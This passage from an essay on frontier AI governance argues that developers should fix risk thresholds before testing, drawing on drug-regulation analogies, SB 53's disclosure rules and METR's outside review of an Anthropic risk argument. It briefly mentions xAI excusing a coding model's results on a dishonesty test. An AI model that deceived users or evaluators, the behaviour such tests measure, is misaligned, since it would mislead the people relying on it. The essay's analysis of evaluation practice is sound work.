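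### Fixing a threshold in advance

The main reason to fix a threshold before testing is that people find reasons to change it afterwards. Suppose a developer judges a false release to be 50 times as bad as a false hold (L = 50), which gives her a limit of 2%, and her estimate comes out at 2.9%. If she lowers the ratio to 30, her limit rises to 3.2% and she can release. Both ratios might have seemed reasonable before the test, but she would have chosen the new one because it permits release.

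xAI made a similar exception for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. It said that the model's results on the dishonesty test did not raise serious concerns, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That may be true, but the critical post points out that the limit in xAI's framework had no exception for coding models.

A threshold that might change also deters fewer bad applicants. In Bates and colleagues' example, a $10 million trial of an ineffective drug loses money on average if the false-approval rate is 0.5%, even when approval is worth $1 billion. But if companies thought there was a 1% chance that the regulator would approve a drug despite a failed trial, an ineffective drug's chance of approval would rise to about 1.5%. The trial would then bring in about $15 million on average, and companies with ineffective drugs would apply.

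Tetenov's result depends on the regulator committing to the rule before companies decide whether to apply. If the rule works and only companies with good products apply, an applicant that fails the test was probably unlucky, and the regulator will be tempted to approve it because doing so would do no harm. But once companies expect such approvals, those with bad products will start applying again.

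There is also a strong case for revisable thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any legal definition of frontier AI must be able to change, because a measure that works now may not work in a year. Its example is pretraining compute, which early regulations used to decide which models they covered. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, so pretraining compute has become a worse guide to their capabilities. Anthropic had a related problem when its tests of biological knowledge could no longer rule out danger.

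These are mostly reasons to revise the tests, though, not the acceptable level of risk. A developer could fix her loss ratio for several years and update the tests whenever better ones appeared. If she had a good reason to change the ratio, such as new defences that made a false release less harmful, she could announce the change before testing the next model and judge the current one by the old limit. A stricter limit can take effect immediately, since there is less reason to suspect a developer who makes release harder for herself.

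SB 53 provides only part of this protection. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently loosen a limit, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a lower standard without a record of what changed and why. Published reasons may be poor, but critics can challenge them.

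### What an outside reviewer adds

Whatever the threshold, someone has to judge whether the evidence meets it, and a developer that bears little of the harm has a reason to judge generously, which is the best argument for outside review. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, although METR accepted the conclusion on other evidence.

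The review mattered even if the conclusion was correct, because a method with a high false-release rate can still reach a correct conclusion. METR doubted the survey of Anthropic's staff partly because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. If the staff would have given much the same answers about a model that could automate research, the survey's likelihood ratio was close to 1. A developer who relied on such surveys would then release dangerous models about as readily as safe ones.

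METR's own tests were better evidence because a model that could do the research would probably have done better on them. METR also recommended other measurements that would give earlier warning of progress. It reviewed the original argument and Anthropic's planned changes, and published the two reviews separately so that readers could compare them.

In the running example, a review like this could change the decision. With 90% confidence in the safety case and the base rate as a fallback, the risk was 2.9%. If a reviewer's objections lowered that confidence to 50%, the risk would rise to 10.5%, and a decision-maker with L = 9 would hold the model instead of releasing it.

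METR's review came too late to influence Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Had METR reviewed the model before release, it would have had only its tests and an argument it found inadequate, without the reassurance of the months that followed. A reviewer who is supposed to influence a release needs access to the evidence beforehand, and the developer needs to have said what it will do if the reviewer disagrees.

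Even an early review would leave the choice of threshold to Anthropic. METR could judge whether the evidence showed that the risk was "very low", but Anthropic had chosen that as the claim to defend. Illinois's auditors may be in the same position in 2028, when they could tell a developer that its risk estimate is too low but not that its threshold is too high.
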